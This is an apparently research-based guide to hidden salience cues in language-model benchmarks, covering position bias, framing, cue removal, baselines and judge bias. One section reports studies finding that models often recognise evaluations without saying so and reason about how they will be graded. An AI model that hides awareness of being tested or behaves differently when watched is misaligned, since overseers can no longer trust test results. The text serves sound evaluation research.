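AbsenceBench is easier than most real cases because the model can compare the text with the original. The finance director's assistant would have no complete copy of the consultant's report to show that a page was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same problem in models that grade other models' work. A judge that assessed clinical notes as a whole approved notes that left out an important fact. Checking for each expected fact separately helped, because the judge could look for specific facts instead of having to notice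 a gap. But this requires someone to know in advance which facts to expect, and in a recognition test the model is often supposed to work that out itself.

### Whether a planted item reveals the test

The reply about pizza toppings suggests that a conspicuous item may also be a cue that the model is being tested. A model that picks up this cue may behave differently, for example by reading more carefully or checking for a trick. Its score would then be a weaker measure of how it handles real documents.

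Recent models can often tell that they are being tested, but they don't always mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the policy think tank IAPS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 could correctly identify evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. In the newer Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic saw hints of the same awareness and a tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though these appeared to have only modest effects on its behavior. The absence of a remark like Claude 3 Opus's is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed anything.

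These findings don't show what made the tests recognizable. It could have been a planted item, an unrealistic scenario or a familiar type of task. In the Claude 3 Opus reply, the model gave the needle's poor fit as its reason for suspecting a test, but this is a single reply, and a model's stated reason may not be the real one. A controlled test could put the same needle into one haystack where it fits and another where it doesn't, then compare how often the model suspects a test and whether its answers change.

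## Does position in the document still decide what a model uses?

An item can also stand out because of where it is. In 2023, models often missed a fact in the middle of a long input but used the same fact easily when it was at the beginning or end. Many newer models can find a single fact almost anywhere, but position still affects some of them, especially when they must draw inferences or when the input contains similar, distracting text.

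### The U-shaped curve of 2023

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave them to models along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search program considered most relevant among those without the answer. Liu and colleagues then moved the answer passage to different places in the list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages:

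| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points when the answer moved from first place to tenth, where it scored slightly below the 56.1% it got without any passages. Liu and colleagues concluded that models did not use long inputs reliably. They proposed that anyone who claims a model does so should show that it performs about equally well with the answer in its best and worst positions.

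The paper's well-known U-shaped curve was deep in only one of these four models. LongChat-13B did best mainly when the answer was near the beginning, and the other two models' accuracy varied by less than five points. Claude-1.3 was also nearly perfect at a simpler task, looking up a random string in a list of up to 300 pairs. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% on that task in the worst case. Putting the question before the list as well as after it raised this to 100%, but it made little difference on the Wikipedia questions.

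### Why the edges might have an advantage

One proposed cause is the transformer's structure. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so every later token can draw on the first. By the second layer, later tokens already carry some of the first token's content, so attending to them passes on more of it. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a network with only attention layers, almost all the influence goes to the first token once there are enough layers.

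Real models also have shortcuts that carry each token's own content past every layer. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, added these to the calculation and treated each attention layer as a plain average over the tokens so far, which is roughly what an untrained model computes. A toy case with three tokens shows the effect. The table gives each token's share of the influence on the final output, assuming that the shortcut supplies half of what each layer passes on:

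| Network | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no shortcut | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, no shortcut | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers with shortcuts | 32% | 24% | 44% |

In the last row, the middle token has the least influence, even though the network is untrained. Chowdhury found the predicted curve in an untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2. Influence here means how much changing a token would alter the output, not whether the model answers correctly. Chowdhury doesn't claim that training can't overcome the pattern.

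Position encodings, which tell a model where each token is, may add to the advantage of the end. Common encodings weaken attention between distant tokens, which favors text close to the question. Wu and colleagues tested this in small networks that had to look up a label in a list of eight items. The right item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists. Deeper networks favored early items more, and the encodings shifted the preference towards recent ones. For an encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty $m$ for each token of distance, the distance with the most influence after about $t$ layers is

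$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

With a penalty of 0.1, this is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 190 after 20. However, Chowdhury found the same U-shape in the untrained model with and without its position encoding, so the U-shape doesn't require the encoding.

Models may also learn to favor the start and end of a document because their training texts put important material there. When Wu and colleagues trained networks on lists where the right item was always first or last, some developed a U-shaped accuracy curve, but not with the other placements tested. In another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that models trained to recall distant items favored the beginning, models trained to recall recent items favored the end, and models trained on both tasks showed the U-shape.

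Training can also reduce the problem. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long text largely overcame the loss in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports a similar improvement in Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on more long texts. Architecture apparently gives a model an initial bias toward certain positions, which training can strengthen or mostly remove. None of these experiments shows how much ordinary training texts contributed to the curve in GPT-3.5-Turbo.

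### The attention basin

Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, measured how much attention models gave each document in a list when they reached the question. In ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the documents at the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle. This pattern disappeared when Yi and colleagues removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together. The extra attention therefore seems to depend on the text being recognizable as a list, not just on how close a document is to the start or end of the input.

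Yi and colleagues then used the pattern to reorder five documents for each question. They put the most relevant document where the model paid the most attention, the next most relevant in the second-best place, and so on. The table compares this with simpler orders on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The figures are average percentages of correct answers:

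| Order of the documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 |
| Most relevant first | 42.63 | 32.85 |
| Most relevant last | 43.55 | 34.50 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 |
| Matched to the model's attention | 44.72 | 34.72 |

Ordering the documents to match each model's attention added about two points over a random order. Putting the most relevant documents at both ends hardly helped on one dataset and lowered the score on the other. Putting the most relevant document last, next to the question, achieved almost half the gain from attention matching on HotpotQA and nearly all of it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Much of the benefit may come from having the most relevant document close to the question.

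The reordering can't show that attention itself caused the improvement, because moving a document changes both its position and the attention it gets. An experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2024), which Chowdhury describes, is better evidence. They subtracted the part of a model's attention that depended only on position, without moving any documents, and the model made significantly better use of the middle of its input.

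### Tests of newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test with newer models. On 500 English questions, the gap between the best and worst of five positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Gaps of two or three points could be largely chance, although most of the models did slightly better at the ends. Letting two DeepSeek models reason before they answered made their results more even across positions.

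This test was easier than the original because the other documents were random instead of closely related to the question. That probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the 2023 models still did worse when the answer was in the middle, even when Liu and colleagues used random documents. Hong and colleagues also found no notable variation across 11 positions in their needle tests, although in their copying task models handled the odd word better when it was near the beginning.

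Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, found larger differences between models. They inserted invented facts at ten depths in versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* cut to ten lengths, then asked questions that required quoting a fact or drawing an inference from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 were almost perfect at quoting facts from every depth. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse with facts in the middle than with facts near the start or end, and its accuracy on inferences fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

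In a second experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through a text as long as each model could take. GPT-5 mini found all ten when they were mostly near the two ends and none when they clustered around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute such failures to the scattering of facts, which they treat as separate from position because Claude Haiku 4.5 also drew few correct inferences from facts near the ends. But position is the more obvious explanation for GPT-5 mini, which failed when the facts were closest together. The comparison also uses only one set of ten facts in each arrangement, so the result is less certain than their significance test suggests.

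Prompt wording also affected accuracy. At the maximum length, telling GPT-5 mini not to make anything up lowered its accuracy at quoting facts from 89% to 72%. Some of its apparent failures to find facts in the middle of the document were therefore cases where it declined to answer, much as with Claude 2.1 and the sandwich needle.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the task itself instead of a clue. They placed an arithmetic problem in the middle or at the end of a text made up of other arithmetic problems, some with solutions and some without. They also tried putting a copy in both places. The table shows how many of 50 problems four recent models solved, as percentages, in texts of 8,000 tokens:

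| Model | Middle, others solved | Middle, others unsolved | End, others unsolved | Both places, others unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 98 | 64 | 100 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98 | 68 | 100 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 98 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 90 | 44 | 100 | 100 |

Putting a problem in the middle of the prompt lowered accuracy only a little when the surrounding problems came with solutions, but a lot when they were unsolved. The models may have answered the wrong problem, since the last unanswered question in a prompt is usually the one the user wants answered. In five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. When ordinary news and encyclopedia text surrounded the problem instead, three of those five models lost almost no accuracy, even at 64,000 tokens.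 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that what they call a positional failure may partly be distraction by similar questions.

These tests suggest that position matters least when a capable model has to look up one fact that nothing else in the text resembles. It still matters for some smaller and cheaper models. It matters more when a model has to infer an answer than when it has to quote one, and most when the surrounding text contains competing answers or tasks. Position may matter less in real search systems. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues that found a marginal effect, because position affected misleading passages as well as useful ones.

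### Order, headings and wording in Gemma 4

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, separated the effect of position from that of wording in Gemma 4-e4b, a small model from Google. Each prompt contained two short documents that recommended different options, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two ways of managing a project. The model then had to choose one. Swapping the documents isn't enough to measure position, because the model may prefer the word "Agile" whatever the documents recommend. Fitch therefore ran each of 13 word pairs in four versions:

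| Version | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | Older, recommends Agile | Newer, recommends Waterfall |
| $e_2$ | Newer, recommends Waterfall | Older, recommends Agile |
| $e_3$ | Older, recommends Waterfall | Newer, recommends Agile |
| $e_4$ | Newer, recommends Agile | Older, recommends Waterfall |

If each $e$ is the model's preference for "Waterfall" on a log scale, the effects are

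$$\text{position} = \frac{e_1 - e_2 - e_3 + e_4}{4}, \qquad \text{framing} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - e_3 - e_4}{4}$$

A general liking for the word "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four versions and cancels out.

Fitch repeated this under ten conditions, which differed in three ways. The headings were either neutral, like "Document A", or described the source, like "Official Guideline" and "Team Update". The two texts were identical apart from the recommended word, worded differently, or written to reinforce the headings. Finally, a pattern such as "is Agile" appeared in both texts, one or neither, to test whether the model was just copying a repeated phrase. The last column shows how many times higher the odds of choosing an option were when its document came first instead of second, converted from Fitch's log scale:

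| Headings | Texts | Texts with the "is" pattern | Advantage of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Identical | 2 | 2.6 |
| Neutral | Identical | 0 | 5.9 |
| Neutral | Reworded | 1 | 2.1 |
| Neutral | Reworded | 0 | 3.6 |
| Descriptive | Identical | 2 | 3.9 |
| Descriptive | Identical | 0 | 3.1 |
| Descriptive | Reworded | 1 | 1.4 |
| Descriptive | Reworded | 0 | 2.6 |
| Descriptive | Reinforce the headings | 2 | 1.5 |
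| Descriptive | Reinforce the headings | 0 | 1.7 |

The model favored the first document in all ten conditions, but the size of this advantage varied greatly with the wording. Copying doesn't explain the advantage, since it was largest without the repeated pattern. The documents in that condition also had the fewest other cues the model could use to choose one.

In the last condition, describing a document as the newer update multiplied the odds of the model choosing its option by about eight, while placing it first multiplied them by 1.7. On Fitch's log scale, framing was about four times as strong as position. The headings and texts both conveyed the framing, so the result doesn't show the effect of a heading alone. It also compares position with meaning, not with another form of salience. Unlike the order, the framing gave the model a reason to choose, because a newer instruction often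 replaces an older one. The study covers one small model, very short documents and one-word answers without reasoning, so the four-to-one ratio may not apply elsewhere.

### Clues that always sit in the same place

If the decisive fact always comes first, last or under its own heading, a benchmark can't separate reasoning from sensitivity to position. Suppose model A answers correctly 90% of the time when the fact is at the end of a document and 60% when it is in the middle, while model B scores 78% in both places. A would rank first if the fact were always at the end, and B would rank first if it were always in the middle. With half the facts in each place, the averages would be 75% and 78%, which hides A's 30-point drop. Benchmark authors should vary the position and report the score for each one.

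A heading can cause a similar problem in the middle of a file. The attention basin depended on visible boundaries between documents. Chowdhury also found that influence in a trained Qwen2 model peaked where one unrelated excerpt met the next, even without a separator. A clue in its own section, like the lawsuit in KWBench's performance-plan task, is at such a boundary, so it may get some of the advantage of being at an edge.

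Many clues, such as the consultant's commission, could appear near the beginning, middle or end of the contract without any change to their wording. Some facts are harder to move. For example, an amendment placed before the clause it amends may be confusing or change the meaning. The surrounding text also has to stay the same, or its effect can't be separated from that of position. Zhang and colleagues examined 11 benchmarks for long inputs and found none that controlled position, surrounding text and length together for reasoning tasks.

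## How to remove the cues from a benchmark document, and check that they are gone

To test whether a model can pick out the decisive fact, an author has to make that fact look like the facts around it. The author also has to check that the fact no longer stands out, because someone who knows the answer can't easily tell how obvious that fact is to others.

### Rewriting the document

The steps below extend Maloo's hardening of KWBench, with examples from the consultant's contract.

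1. List every fact the answer depends on. Here, the consultant wrote the report, the second phase would be a follow-on contract, and the consultant earns 8% of any such contract.
2. Note what makes each fact stand out. In the stand-alone version, the commission has its own paragraph and the word "notably".
3. Rewrite the fact in the style of the text around it. A contract would normally say that the consultant "is entitled to 8% of the value" of a follow-on contract, not that the consultant "earns 8%".
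4. Group it with similar facts.
5. Vary its position from document to document.
6. Delete any comment that interprets the facts for the reader.
7. Ask readers who don't know the answer to pick the line that looks out of place.

Grouping is easy to get wrong. The earlier mid-paragraph version puts the commission between the travel costs and the record keeping, but it is still the only percentage in the contract. A program that searched for percent signs would find it immediately. A better version surrounds it with other percentages:

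> Invoices are due after thirty days, with a 2% discount for payment within ten. The consultant is entitled to 8% of the value of any follow-on contract and to interest of 1% a month on overdue sums. The consultant pays for local travel up to 3% of fees.

A random draw should decide the clue's position, since an author who always hides it in the middle creates a new pattern. Li and colleagues similarly used a code computed from each scenario's identification number to order the two answers in CORE-100. The constraint-heavy action came first in 43 scenarios and second in 57.

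Editorial comment can take the form of a calculation or a label. Maloo found that one KWBench file about an acquisition already gave the price as a multiple of the company's financial results, and that a fraud file listed the suspicious patterns sorted by confidence. Maloo replaced both with the raw data so that the model has to interpret it.

The readers in the last step should not see the finance director's request, or they will look for relevant lines instead of odd ones. Suppose 20 readers each pick one line from a document of 25. If they picked at random, the clue would get 0.8 votes on average and would have less than a 1% chance of getting at least four, so four votes are a warning sign. But some readers may choose the commission because of what it says rather than how it looks. To find out, the author can show other readers a version in which the 8% is a harmless charge in the same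 place. If that charge gets as many votes, the line's form is probably the problem.

### Rules from exam writing

Educators have dealt with similar cues for decades. A student who doesn't know the material can gain marks by picking the option that differs from the rest, or the only one that fits the question grammatically. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) checked 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules from an educational rubric. The rules require, for example, that every option fit the grammar of the question and that the wrong options be plausible.

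In document tests, the grammar rule corresponds to writing the clue in the same style as the text around it. The plausibility rule means that the neighboring facts must also look as if they could matter. If a contract's other terms are about parking and stationery, the commission is the only serious candidate, however plainly the author words it.

Other rules in the rubric require clear wording and discourage vague terms such as "mostly". They matter here because an author can make a clue less noticeable by making it vague, which makes the question harder for a different reason. Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest, though the flawed questions may also have been harder for other reasons. Leaving them out moved some models by up to two places in the ranking. Judge models also identified the flaws. The best single judge agreed with human annotators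 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed 74% of the time.

Benchmarks based on real student exams had far fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically. This suggests that the educators' rules help in practice, although exam questions also differ from the others in subject and purpose.

### Rules and classifiers that should fail

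The easiest check is to run a few simple programs that guess where the clue is. One picks the shortest paragraph, another the longest sentence, and another any sentence with a word such as "notably" or "important". If one of them finds the clue much more often than chance, the author has more rewriting to do.

A trained classifier can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. Zhao and colleagues trained one to spot marked requirements from their wording, and tested it only on documents that were not in its training data. Otherwise, it might have relied on a name or phrase from the same document instead of a general pattern.

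A benchmark author can do the same by labeling each sentence as a clue or not. With 100 clues among 2,500 sentences, a classifier that was only guessing would usually have an AUC between about 0.44 and 0.56. A higher AUC may reflect the clues' topic rather than a fault in the layout. If every clue concerns a commission, for example, the classifier will learn the word "commission". Adding harmless sentences about commissions to the documents would make this shortcut useless.

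The author can also measure how well the clue fits its context, using the similarity score that Hong and colleagues applied to needles. A clue that scores lower than nearly every other sentence in its document is probably off-topic. This check can't replace the others because it only compares meanings, and a sentence that fits its context well can still stand out because it has its own paragraph.

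### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a model that answers each test item using only part of it. If the missing part is needed to answer correctly, the baseline should do no better than guessing.

The method is well established in natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence (the premise) supports a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. A program that sees only the hypothesis has nothing to compare it with. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested this kind of program on ten datasets and recommended that reports on future datasets include such a baseline. In one case cited by *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), a hypothesis-only program scored 35 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer. Word choice is one reason.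 People who wrote "neither" hypotheses often added words such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", according to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025).

For the consultant's file, the author could leave out the contract and give the model only the report, the warehouse figures and the request. If the model still warns of a conflict of interest, it is relying on a general association between consultants and such conflicts. A baseline for salience would supply only the parts that stand out, such as headings, one-line paragraphs and bold text. If the model can pass with only those parts, the layout reveals the answer.

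Some patterns only help a model that has had a chance to learn them. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked for such patterns in benchmarks about images and videos. They split each benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four of them and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until they had scored every question. The model never saw an image. The table shows its average score, in percent, with and without this training:

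| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench build their questions from templates, which left strong patterns. For example, the answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". The small trained model learned almost nothing from MMMU, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, probably from general knowledge. An author therefore needs to test both a small model trained on the benchmark and a strong model that wasn't, because they can expose different weaknesses.

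Brown and colleagues also removed the most predictable 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. For a model trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without the video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the gap widened because of which questions were removed. But the removal also changed what the benchmark covers, since it took out 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Rewriting an item instead of deleting it avoids this problem.

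A baseline that fails doesn't prove that the benchmark is free of cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples that a program got wrong from the hypothesis alone but right when it was also given the last noun of the premise. Similarly, if the consultant's name appears in both the report and the contract only when there is a conflict, a model can score well by matching names. A baseline given only one of the two documents couldn't detect this pattern.

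A successful baseline also does not prove that models take the shortcut. Balepur and colleagues looked at questions that models could answer from the options alone and found that the models had often worked out what the question must be. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, excluding these cases reduced the share of apparent shortcuts from 83% to 6%. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a more direct check, which uses the same logic as paired versions. The tester changes the part that the baseline leaves out and sees whether a model with the full input changes its answer.

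### A worked experiment with paired versions

Suppose an author has 100 files like the consultant's and prepares four versions of each. All the numbers here are invented. The author gives every version to the same model in a separate conversation and counts how often it names the conflict of interest:

| Version | Conflict named |
|---|---|
| Conspicuous clue, in its own paragraph with "notably" | 72% |
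| Plain clue, in the middle of a paragraph | 44% |
| Plain clue, with a conspicuous distractor elsewhere | 36% |
| No clue | 10% |

In the last version, the author replaces the commission with a harmless charge of 8%, so the document keeps its length and percentages.

The clue's prominence effect is 72 − 44 = 28 points, the distractor effect is 44 − 36 = 8 points, and selectivity in the plain version is 44 − 10 = 34 points. An author who published only the conspicuous version would report 72% for a model that scores 44% without the added prominence, and some of that 44% may reflect general suspicion.

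The margin of error depends on how many documents changed the result. Say the model named the conflict only in the conspicuous version of 34 documents and only in the plain version of 6. It named the conflict in both versions of 38 documents and in neither version of 22. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of documents that changed in each direction and $n$ is the total, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

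$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

With $b = 34$, $c = 6$ and $n = 100$, this is 0.28 ± 0.11, or about 17 to 39 points. The prominence effect is clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain.

The distractor effect is less clear. If 14 documents changed for the worse and 6 for the better, its interval would run from about −1 to 17 points, so chance could explain it. With 400 documents and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 12. These formulas also assume the documents are independent. A hundred contracts made from ten templates contain less information than a hundred separate contracts, so the true intervals would be wider.

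The distractor version adds a sentence and also makes it conspicuous, so the 8 points could come from either change. A further version with the same sentence in the middle of a paragraph would separate the two effects.

The other useful addition is a conspicuous harmless line, such as "Notably, the consultant charges 8% interest on overdue invoices." If the model warned of a conflict in 25% of these documents, its selectivity would be 72 − 25 = 47 points in the conspicuous format, compared with 34 in the plain format. The 28-point prominence effect would then consist of a 15-point general rise in warnings and a 13-point improvement in the model's response to the commission.

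### Clues buried too deep

An author can also hide the clue too well. If a competent reader would miss it, the test measures the ability to spot obscure details instead of reasoning.

In *WORTH Benchmark* (October 2026), Zou and Xu used narrative techniques to make the clues in two Chinese mystery stories less noticeable without changing their logical role. They had already decided on the key clues and their place in the chain of reasoning before the stories were complete. In one story, a man limps on his left leg after a fight and holds his crutch under his left arm. People normally hold a crutch on the side opposite the injury, so his choice of side suggests that he is faking. But the fight seems to explain the crutch, so a reader has little reason to think about it.

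Each model had to select the sentences it considered key clues and name the people involved in the killing. In the first story, 12 of the 120 sentences were key clues. The six models found between 2.2 and 3.4 of them on average, while 12 sentences picked at random would include 1.2 on average. In the second story, only 6 of the 37 usable answers included the crutch, and 5 of the 20 key clues appeared in no answer. The models selected one incriminating sentence 25 times but never selected the sentence next to it, which gave a partial alibi.

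In 31 of the 37 answers, the models also named the same three characters, none of whom counted as correct. Zou and Xu suggest that the models may not search enough for evidence against a convincing theory, but they acknowledge that the concealment may have been too strong. The story also contained several deaths, and the question didn't specify which of them it was about.

Human scores would help decide between these explanations. Thousands of people have played the stories as online games, but Zou and Xu have not yet published the players' results. They also propose marking the key clues to see whether the models' conclusions change, and changing the evidence so that a different answer becomes correct. They have not run either test, or compared more and less conspicuous versions of the same clue. WORTH is therefore an example of how to make a clue less prominent while keeping its role, but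 it doesn't measure how much prominence matters.

Benchmark authors can avoid burying a clue too deeply by testing the document on two groups of readers. Readers without the request should not pick the clue as the odd line out, but most practitioners who have the request and enough time should find it. If the practitioners miss it too, the author should make it easier to find. KWBench has no such human baseline, so some of its low scores could be due to buried clues.

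The practitioners may also find evidence that the author left off the list. All 37 answers to the second WORTH story included a sentence about how the victim died and the footprints around the body. That sentence earned no points because Zou and Xu considered it part of the puzzle, not a clue to the solution.

### Freezing the items before testing

Benchmark authors differ on whether to test items on a model while writing them. SaliTrap rewrote items until a model failed them, whereas Li and colleagues froze CORE-100's items before testing any model on them. They froze each item by recording its hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash.

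Selecting items by failure can make a model look much worse than it is. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly. If an author keeps only the roughly 200 items it fails, its score on them is zero, but on a second attempt it would get about 80% of them right. Testing each item several times before keeping it would remove most of this error, but the items would still be biased toward the particular weaknesses of the models used to select them.

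Rewriting can also produce many versions of the same idea. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* reports keeping the five best candidates for each starting scenario, so SaliTrap's 1,145 items may cover as few as 229 different situations. A margin of error that treated all the items as independent would be too narrow.

CORE-100 was not completely independent of model results either. Its scenarios developed out of HOB. Li and colleagues also froze them in three batches of 54, 28 and 18, and recorded each batch's hash before testing models on it. Results from the first batch could in principle have influenced the later ones. They therefore checked the first batch alone, and ordinary accuracy still overstated the performance of all eight models with results for it.

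An author who freezes the items can't know in advance whether they will be hard enough to tell models apart. Five of the ten models answered at least 96% of CORE-100's Active questions correctly. A reasonable compromise is to test one model on a practice set to learn which kinds of item are difficult, then write new items of those kinds and freeze them. The author should still report that model's score separately, because its weaknesses shaped the test.

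### Patterns left by a rewriting model

Rewriting hundreds of documents by hand is slow, so an author may ask a language model to do it. The model's rewrite can replace the old cues with new ones. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting (2024) had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses in place of human crowdworkers. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis predicted the label with 86% to 96% accuracy.

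Different writers can also leave similar patterns. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a classifier trained on human-written hypotheses correctly labeled 72% of other human hypotheses and 88% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 apparently reproduced some of the human patterns in a stronger form. Rewriting with a different model from the one used for the test is therefore not a complete safeguard.

If a model rewrites only the clue, that sentence may be the only one in the document with the model's style. It is safer to have the model rewrite the whole paragraph, along with similar paragraphs in documents that contain no clue. The author should then run the classifier again.

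A rewrite can also change the facts. Balepur and colleagues gave three models flawed TruthfulQA questions and a list of the flaws to correct. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the questions acquired a new flaw. They also found that some of the supposedly wrong options that models had written for another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, were right. One question asked how much an element's atomic number changes. The correct answer was "zero", but a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option.

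A model rewriting the consultant's contract might change "any follow-on contract" to "follow-on work already agreed". The new sentence would read well but remove the conflict of interest. Someone should therefore compare every rewrite with the original, as the two auditors did for each pair in CORE-100.

Even small, carefully checked edits can make a document read less naturally. CORE-100's raters gave the Active versions an average of 4.0 to 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness, depending on the round, and the Removed versions 3.3 to 3.6. A model could respond to the slight awkwardness as well as to the missing constraint, so an author should collect naturalness ratings for both versions and try to make them equal.

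### What to tell the judge

Telling a judge model what an item is meant to test can bias how it grades free-form answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100 that they had already scored with a program. One set of instructions described the constraint in the Active version, such as a drive-through requiring a vehicle, even when the answer was to the Removed version.

With these instructions, the judge graded all 360 answers to versions that contained the constraint correctly. But it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to the Removed versions wrong. Its grades would have given the models an accuracy of 1% on the 120 Removed questions in this sample, compared with 80% under the program's grades. When the instructions contained only the question, its correct answer and the model's response, the judge agreed with the program in all 480 cases.

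In the experiment with the consultant's files, a judge that expects a conflict of interest in every document might count a vague suggestion to get a second opinion as identifying one. This would inflate the 10% in the version without the clue and make the model look less selective than it is. The author should ask the judge only whether the answer states that the consultant would profit from the second phase, and should not tell the judge which version the model received.

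People should also regrade a sample of answers from every version. On HOB, two annotators agreed with the judge on 75% and 87% of the answers to questions without a constraint, compared with 89% to 97% for the other kinds of question. An average over all the answers would have hidden most of this difference.
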